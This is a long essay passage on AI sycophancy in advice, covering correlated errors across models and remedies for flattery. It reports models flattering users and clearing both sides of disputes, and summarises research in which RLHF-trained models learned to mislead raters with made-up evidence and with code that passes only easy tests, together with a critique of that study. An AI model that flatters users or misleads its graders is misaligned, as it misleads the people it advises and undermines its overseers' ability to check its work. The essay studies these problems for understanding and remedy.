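Leaders can also receive AI-written advice without using an assistant themselves. In November 2026, a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (2026). Downing Street replied that the aide had wanted feedback on a draft and that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*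 (2026). The episode shows that a member of a head of government's staff has used AI, but the request was about style rather than policy.

The US military uses assistants on a much larger scale. By June 2026, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and officials spoke openly about using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In September, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok and offered the platform to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

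A leader's preferences can shape an assistant's advice even when a staff member writes the prompt, because the staff member may write it to please the leader. Suppose an official knows that the minister favours a new rail line and asks an assistant to set out the case for it. The assistant goes along with the official, who was already going along with the minister. The minister then receives a well-organised paper that mentions neither the instruction nor the official's doubts. If the minister checks the paper with their own assistant and mentions liking the idea, that assistant may agree too. The minister may take this as independent confirmation, even though their own preference produced both agreements.

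CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had almost boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with AI. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which came from four people familiar with the incident. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

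The incident is evidence that a familiar format can make a weak conclusion look like the work of experienced analysts. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chatbot was telling anyone what they wanted to hear, but a sycophantic conclusion would benefit from the same formatting and might be harder to catch. The officials discovered this error by comparing the report with its sources. That check works well on a false claim about cargo, but not on a selection of accurate facts that leaves out the inconvenient ones.

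### An adviser with no career to protect

Powerful people may well have more to gain from AI advice than anyone else. A deputy who tells a minister that a favourite project is failing may lose a promotion, a risk that an AI assistant doesn't face. ChatGPT's first answer to Kim suggests that it can give a chief executive bad news. Wilkins gives a more striking example in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*. The GenAI.mil chatbot reportedly described an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike as "unambiguously illegal" and said that a service member would have to disobey it, in the same week that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched the platform.

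A junior officer who said the same thing about an order from Hegseth's department would take a considerable risk. But Hegseth wasn't the person asking the chatbot, and a user who words a question critically may get a critical answer. A better test of the chatbot's independence would be to describe the same events as a supporter of the strike would and see whether its legal opinion changed.

Even a fairly sycophantic assistant could help a leader whose human advisers are even more sycophantic. Suppose a president considers 40 bad plans, and frightened advisers object to only 6 of them. If the assistant objects to 16, the president would hear more than twice as many warnings. But a manager whose frank colleagues object to 32 of the 40 would lose half of those warnings by switching to the same assistant.

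This complicates the prediction that sycophantic assistants do the most damage to people whose advisers already hold back. The damage depends on whether the assistant adds to the human advice or replaces it, and on how much of that advice was honest. A leader surrounded by yes-men has little honest advice to lose, so the danger may be greater for a leader who still has a few candid advisers and stops listening to them because the assistant is more pleasant.

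A few studies have tested AI as a policy adviser. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. In each round, the AI council produced a long list of recommendations covering nearly every angle, while the human council concentrated on the few issues it thought most urgent. The AI suggested some things the people hadn't considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid.

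Long lists are useful when a group of advisers has overlooked something, but they may do little to protect against a leader's own biases. A president with a favourite option can usually find it on a list of twenty and ignore the rest. Good human advisers also tell the president which problem should stop the plan, and keep raising it. The exercise used models that are now more than two years old and compared the recommendations of two councils, so it is weak evidence of whether a current assistant would contradict a president who had already made up their mind.

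Researchers could test whether an assistant defers to rank by giving it the same flawed plan many times and changing only who presents it. An assistant that objected as often to a head of government as to an intern would have an advantage over most human staff. If it objected less often to the head of government, it may have picked up deference to rank in training. The experiment should also vary how confident the person sounds, because leaders may get more agreement simply by stating their opinions more firmly.

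An assistant that passed this test might not stay candid, because some powerful users have control over it that ordinary users lack. A head of government or defence secretary may be able to change the instructions for a whole department's assistant, or replace a blunt assistant with a more agreeable competitor.

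## One AI adviser for millions of people

A ruler surrounded by flatterers can still learn something from their disagreements, because courtiers compete for favour and one may point out flaws in another's plan. An AI assistant usually has no rival in the conversation, and if the user asks a friend for a second opinion, the friend may have consulted the same assistant.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. OpenAI serves them with several models, and a user's instructions and past conversations can change the replies. But a single model can still advise many millions of people.

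### Five advisers or five copies

Suppose someone puts a yes-or-no question to five advisers, each of whom is wrong 30% of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, three or more of them are wrong in about 16% of cases:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

If a single AI adviser is wrong in 30% of cases, consulting five copies of the same model doesn't help when they always make the same errors. The majority is still wrong in 30% of cases.

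The person also loses agreement as a useful signal. Five independent advisers all agree only 17% of the time, but when they do, they are right about 99% of the time. The copies always agree, and they are right 70% of the time. Someone who hears the same answer from a colleague, a sister and a chatbot may feel almost certain, even if the colleague and sister got their answer from the same chatbot.

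A single adviser still beats the five independent ones if it is wrong less than 16% of the time, so people could gain from all consulting one very good model. But when that model is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, and they can't correct one another.

Real copies don't give identical answers, because a model chooses its words partly at random. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which examined majority votes on competition mathematics, notes that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes despite this randomness. It estimates how many independent votes a group of N is worth from the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

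independent votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means one adviser's errors don't help you predict another's, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same questions.

### Asking a different company's model

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

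Later tests also found that models from different companies make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

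The table applies these correlations to five advisers who are each wrong 30% of the time. The middle column assumes that all five give the same answer in some cases and err independently in the rest.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the majority is wrong | Independent votes the five are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 5 |
| 0.2 (human forecasters) | 19% | 2.8 |
| 0.42 (models as judges) | 22% | 1.9 |
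| 0.77 (models as forecasters) | 27% | 1.2 |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 1 |

The loss also shows up in practice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models that were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 83% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote didn't reliably select it.

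Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often many models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. A weaker model can be a more independent check. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and weaker, openly available ones had a correlation of only 0.07, although adding the weaker models didn't always make the majority answer more accurate.

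### Similar ideas

People also ask AI assistants for things that have no single correct answer, such as a motto or a product description. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, based on real conversations, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

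*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. But responses that express different ideas still score about 0.7 if they answer the same request, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

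Neither study had a reliable human comparison, which is a serious gap. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so human responses might not have been much more original. The evidence that models share errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people's ideas more alike.

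### Telling both sides they are right

Sycophancy works against this uniformity, because an assistant that adapts to each user gives different answers to people who disagree. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ELEPHANT*, using the paired stories that Naveed and Fain later used. They took Reddit posts whose writers the forum had found not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared the narrator in both versions in 48% of the disputes.

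The researchers also let the models answer freely and checked whether they accepted each narrator's framing of the dispute without questioning it.

| Model | Cleared both parties | Accepted both parties' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |

GPT-5 rarely gave contradictory verdicts, but it accepted both sides' accounts more often than GPT-4o did. If two people consulted it about the same dispute, it would probably leave each person's version of events unchallenged, even though it might not tell both that they were right.

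In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a story leaves out what the narrator did wrong, a model that clears the narrator may be misinformed rather than sycophantic. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Real people also leave out awkward details when they describe a quarrel, so both parties may still feel vindicated, whether the model is sycophantic or misinformed.

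*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the verdict a model gave when assessing an action independently with the one it gave when replying to the person responsible. When replying to the person, GPT-5 switched from blaming them to clearing them at a rate of 40.6%, and from clearing them to blaming them at a rate of 3.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 27.7% and zero.

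Newer assistants are still sycophantic, but how much depends on how people reach them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four assistants through their public websites and their developer interfaces. The assistants were generally more sycophantic on the websites. But on the two-sided test, DeepSeek V4 cleared both parties in 43% of disputes on its website and in 82.3% through the developer interface. Most researchers use the developer interfaces, so their results may not describe what the public sees.

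### When a group consults the same assistant

A group can make worse decisions with a candid assistant than with a sycophantic one, because everyone who follows the candid one makes the same errors. Suppose five partners in a firm are deciding by majority vote whether to open a second shop. If each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a candid assistant that is also wrong 30% of the time, the firm is wrong 30% of the time. If the assistant instead endorses whatever each partner already thinks, the error rate stays at 16%.

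In this example, the sycophantic assistant does less damage than the candid one because it leaves the partners' differences intact. The candid assistant is the better choice only if it is wrong less than 16% of the time. But the sycophantic assistant may make all five partners more confident, and those who lose the vote may believe that an impartial expert supported them.

People can't settle a private quarrel by voting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, flattery made people less willing to make amends, and an assistant may flatter both sides of a quarrel. Researchers could test whether this makes agreement less likely by giving both parties in real disputes the same assistant and counting how many disputes end in agreement.

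### Whether other advice gets crowded out

Friends and family could correct an assistant's mistakes if people still asked them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines this in five studies with 3,075 people. In one, 592 participants discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who used the agreeable chatbot then expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26).

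The longest study assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from people close to them, but they spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did.

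This is evidence that human advice becomes less appealing, but not that people stop seeking it. The effects were small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The group without a chatbot didn't complete the weekly surveys, so the comparison can't show whether the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. But time spent together is a poor measure of how much advice people seek. Someone who feels they have already talked through a quarrel might see a friend as often as before and not mention the quarrel.

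An additional experiment, with 1,099 people, had a more reassuring result. A single conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did.

### Competition and central fixes

People also use search engines, but ChatGPT now handles some of that searching too. OpenAI said that search usage in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. Several developers offer competing assistants, but OpenAI said that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, at a time when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users.

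Competition should still help more against flattery than against shared errors. On the two-sided test, models cleared both parties between 15% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, so switching could make a large difference. A user who switches to escape a common misconception has less to gain, because the leading models often share it. But users may not switch to the more candid assistant. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

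The best argument for having one adviser is that a developer can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI replaced its April 2025 version of GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody could correct millions of flattering friends that way. If 1% of OpenAI's weekly users ask about a quarrel, a model that wrongly takes the user's side 10 percentage points less often would give 1.2 million people a better answer each week. Tests are also more useful when many people share a model, because a fault that researchers find probably affects many of its users.

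But a bad update spreads just as fast, and a developer can only fix a fault that someone has noticed. Giving a model both sides of a dispute can expose its sycophancy. A misconception that all the leading models share is harder to find, because a user who checks one assistant against another will see them agree. To catch a shared mistake about Colombian law, for example, someone would have to read the statute.

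## Separating the source of reward from the person being advised

One way to get more honest advice is to stop the person who receives it from setting the adviser's pay. The strongest test of this remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

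The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

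Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Auditors under the old system tended to report figures just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The table shows how often this happened with particulates, an air pollutant.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
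|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the choice.

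The researchers tested all the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show that independent pay is enough by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy also helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomise that change.

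AI assistants differ from the audit case in two important ways. Plants wanted false reports to mislead the regulator, but flattery misleads the users themselves, so they have more reason to welcome reform. The auditors also adjusted to whoever paid them, while a new grader may have to train existing habits out of a model, including the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found before preference training.

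### Who could grade the answers instead

Developers have at least four alternatives to letting users reward the answers they like.

| Remedy | Who scores the answer | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party rating | A person other than the user | The conversation |
| Principle-based grading | Another AI | The conversation and a set of written rules |
| Checks of correctness | An expert or a program | Whether the answer is right |
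| Hindsight rating | The user, or a simulated user | The conversation and what happened afterwards |

Developers already use the first of these widely, in the form of paid raters. OpenAI partly abandoned the separation when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's rewards. No one appears to have tested the remedy by training two otherwise identical models, one on users' ratings and the other on outsiders' ratings.

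An outsider's independence also depends on the instructions they receive. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a project that collected ratings of the same conversations from the participants and from three outsiders. The researchers told the outsiders to judge each conversation as if they were the user. That makes sense for a study of what users enjoy, but a rater who follows this instruction while grading an assistant might reward flattery as the user would. It would be safer to ask raters whether the answer was accurate, or fair to the other person in a quarrel.

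### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters with nothing to gain from flattery can still be taken in by a persuasive answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a well-known warning about this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used rewards meant to imitate human judgment to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both earned more for judging correctly.

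| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. They had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests a rater was likely to try.

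Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at any length. Under those conditions, training could teach a model to sound right without making it more accurate. When Fluri and his colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

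The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests with human raters. The missing text also didn't fully explain the result, because when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

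The original experiment is poor evidence about what training on human ratings does when everyone has the information they need, but it is better evidence about what happens when the graders can't check, which is common enough to worry about. The Gujarat engineers took their own samples from the plants' chimneys and pipes. A rater who reads only the assistant's answer is more like an inspector who reads only the auditor's report, and paying that inspector for accuracy wouldn't help much.

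### Written rules and an AI grader

An AI grader can read a long document in seconds, so it avoids one limitation of human raters. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In this method, a language model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices train the reward model. A developer can write a principle against flattery and apply it to millions of answers.

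The most encouraging evidence is that sycophancy fell after OpenAI made a sycophancy score part of GPT-5's reward. Like the agreement penalty, this method works only if the scoring detects sycophancy reliably.

A sycophantic model can still be used to check another for sycophancy, because a model can be a better judge than it is an adviser. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, who found that an objection swayed models more when the user raised it in the next message of a conversation than when the models evaluated the same two positions side by side. A grader that sees both positions at once is therefore less likely to be swayed by the user's position than the assistant was.

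*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that researchers usually don't check automatic scores for sycophancy against people's perceptions. Klem and Peters did this by having two people score a sample of answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Developers who use an AI grader in training need to repeat this check regularly, because the assistant may learn to please the grader instead of the user.

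### Checking whether the answer is right

Where a correct answer exists, a developer can reward it directly. Wen and colleagues trained another set of models this way, and those models became more accurate. When they were wrong, they misled raters far less often than the models trained on imitated human judgment.

Even accurate training examples can teach a model to agree too readily. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the training examples showed users proposing correct answers to simple arithmetic problems and the assistant confirming them. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. None of the examples had required it to disagree, so a developer who relies on correctness has to include many examples in which the user is mistaken.

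### Rating advice after seeing what happened

Most advice can't be marked right or wrong when it is given, but its consequences may show whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ratings given after the outcome was known. Their main example was a shopping assistant that could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. If a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, an assistant could please the customer by falsely saying that one did, but only until the television arrived.

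The researchers used a larger language model to play the customer, who talked to the assistant, chose a product or none, and compared the service with that of another assistant. One version of the assistant learned from comparisons made straight after the decision, and the other learned from comparisons made after the customer found out whether the product met the requirement.

The outcomes were simulated too, without using what the assistant told the customer. The simulation could be wrong about what would happen, but its errors don't reward the assistant for lying, because describing a product dishonestly can't improve the simulated outcome.

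Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 real people. They scored how well each purchase served the buyer, from −1 for a product that failed the requirement to 1 for the cheapest one that met it. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
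| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on users' ratings. People liked the two assistants about equally when they made their decisions, although one was leading many of them into purchases they would regret. The result also counts against assuming that AI graders solve the problem, because the immediate ratings used in training came from a language model, which rewarded false claims it could not check.

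The evidence that training on hindsight ratings reduces sycophancy in particular is much weaker. On a separate benchmark, 68.5% of the original model's responses were sycophantic, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. Overselling a television is also different from agreeing with a customer who has already made up their mind.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because the buyer soon finds out whether the television has 8K resolution. But someone who stops speaking to a sister on an assistant's advice may wait years for a clear result, and may never learn how a reconciliation would have gone. Even in the shopping test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they might not blame an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

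### Personal advice and what only users know

Matters of taste have no correct answer to check against, and personal advice often has no agreed one, so researchers have used other people's opinions instead, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Reddit forum's verdicts. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated answers to questions about well-being without knowing whether they were written by Reddit users or by GPT-4o or GPT-5.

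Experts of this kind can independently judge some things well, such as whether an answer is careful and practical. But they read the same one-sided account that the assistant did. If the person asking left out the cruel remark that started the quarrel, the expert won't know about it either.

Only users know what they meant by a question, whether the explanation made sense to them and whether the instructions worked. A developer who ignores this may train an assistant that gives good answers to questions users didn't ask. Another risk is treating every adjustment to the user as a fault. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests that vary the user's described background can fail to distinguish sycophancy from personalisation, and a beginner and a professor may well need different answers.

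Developers should be able to keep much of the information in user feedback without letting users reward flattery. They could ask about something the user can observe, such as whether the code ran, instead of asking for a thumbs-up, which also reflects how pleasant the answer was. They could also use complaints to choose which conversations an independent grader should examine, instead of turning each complaint into a lower reward.

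Users could also have a say in the rules. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they expect of AI. The same people might still prefer a flattering answer about their own business plan. Asking them in advance how an assistant should behave would draw on their preference for truthfulness without rewarding flattery, much as a company can help write an auditing standard without paying for a favourable audit.

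### Asking copies of the same adviser

Users can also test an AI for flattery in a way that no royal court could test a courtier. A king could ask a courtier the same question twice, pretending to hold opposite opinions, but the courtier would remember the first conversation. Separate copies of a model have no access to each other's conversations if any memory feature is off, so a user can tell one copy that they favour a plan and another that they oppose it. If each copy agrees with the opinion it was given, its agreement is little evidence of whether the plan is good.

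This is especially useful for personal advice and matters of taste, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It also avoids mistaking a model's fixed preference for sycophancy, which is easy to do with a single question. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than films. But it disagreed about as often with a user who preferred films, so it seems to have favoured books. On cats and dogs, it tended to agree with the user whichever they preferred.

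Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned the comparison into a score. They gave six models questions about quarrels, contested public issues and which of two answers was better, and added remarks that leaned towards or away from one reply. The score for that reply is:

score = log₁₀(share choosing it when the user leans towards it / share choosing it when the user leans away)

A model that chooses a reply 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second scores log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. A model that ignores the user's leaning scores 0, and one that leans against the user scores below 0.

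On the quarrels, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.35) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3). Scores tended to rise as the user sounded more certain. Very high scores can mislead, because the researchers add a millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, means only that it chose one reply about 93% of the time when the user leaned towards that reply and never when the user leaned away from it.

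The same idea can reduce sycophancy as well as measure it. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. Bhalla and Gligorić got better results by showing models ten worked examples of considering what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. On the public issues, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded certain. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against users, ended at −0.37, so it chose a reply less than half as often when the user favoured it. Such contrarian answers are hardly more informative than sycophantic ones.

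A low score doesn't guarantee good advice either. A model can score low while repeating a popular misconception to everyone, or while giving both users the same verdict but flattering them in its tone. A user's opinion can also be evidence, so the ideal score isn't always zero.

Developers can also train models on paired questions. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a "teacher" sees a plain question, while a "student" sees it with a user's argument for a wrong answer and learns to respond as the teacher would. If the user's suggestion is always wrong in training, the student may learn to ignore users altogether. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which models follow suggestions less but don't learn which ones deserve weight. *Position* (2026),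 which argues for consistency training, acknowledges that it has amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw.

Buchan found a similar side effect when changing a model's internal activity to discourage agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. But its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14%.

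Training a model on paired questions also makes them less useful for testing it, much as training GPT-4o on users' ratings made its success with users less informative. A developer who uses paired questions for both should test with kinds of pressure that weren't in the training. *SyPS* (2026) is a starting point. It has eight versions of each question, which keep the user's situation the same but vary things like how confident or upset the user sounds and whether other people are said to agree.

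## Devil's advocacy and structured dissent as models for AI assistants

A leader who suspects that advisers are holding back can order one of them to argue against a proposal, whatever that adviser believes. This is called devil's advocacy, after the Catholic Church official who used to argue against candidates for sainthood. The method seems well suited to AI assistants, because a user can ask an assistant to argue the other side by typing one sentence, and the assistant has no promotion or friendships to lose.

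### How well it works among people

The best-known comparison is *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, in which Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of students work on a business case in one of three ways:

- In the consensus groups, members discussed the case freely until everyone could accept a decision.
- In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half criticised it, and the planners revised it until both halves could accept it.
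- In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half also had to write a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

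Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using structured conflict did significantly better than their members' average individual work, whereas consensus groups did not. Structured conflict seems to have helped because the order to criticise drew out knowledge that members already had. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, and structured conflict again led to better decisions.

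Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy also led to better decisions than following an expert's plan that nobody was assigned to oppose. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, describe the earlier research as favouring both techniques over expert advice without conflict. However, these comparisons show only that organised criticism is better than none, not how an assigned critic compares with a colleague who actually thinks the plan is bad.

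### Assigned and authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, made that comparison. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a case, and each learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants thought B really held this view, while others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

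The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were identical in both conditions. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons to support their original view, instead of exploring other possibilities.

In a further experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared an authentic dissenter, who held the opposing view, with three devil's advocates. Participants knew that one advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that another privately disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third thought. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions from participants than any of the three advocates.

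Surprisingly, the advocate who believed the assigned argument didn't do as well as the authentic dissenter, perhaps because people treat an assigned argument as a performance. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A real dissenter might win you over or concede, and you would learn something either way, but a devil's advocate keeps arguing only because that is the job.

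People can reasonably discount assigned dissent somewhat. If a colleague with her own knowledge of the market objects to a plan unprompted, the fact that she objects is evidence against it, even before she gives a reason. That evidence is gone if the boss told her to object. But her reasons are just as good as before, and Nemeth's participants seem to have made less use of those too.

### Ordering an assistant to disagree

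A user can have an AI assistant play devil's advocate by asking for objections to a particular plan or by giving it a standing instruction to challenge everything. A developer or company can assign a second model to criticize the first one's answer, or add an AI dissenter to a group discussion.

Hall and Hart (2026) studied a chatbot that challenges users' views in *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the study in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

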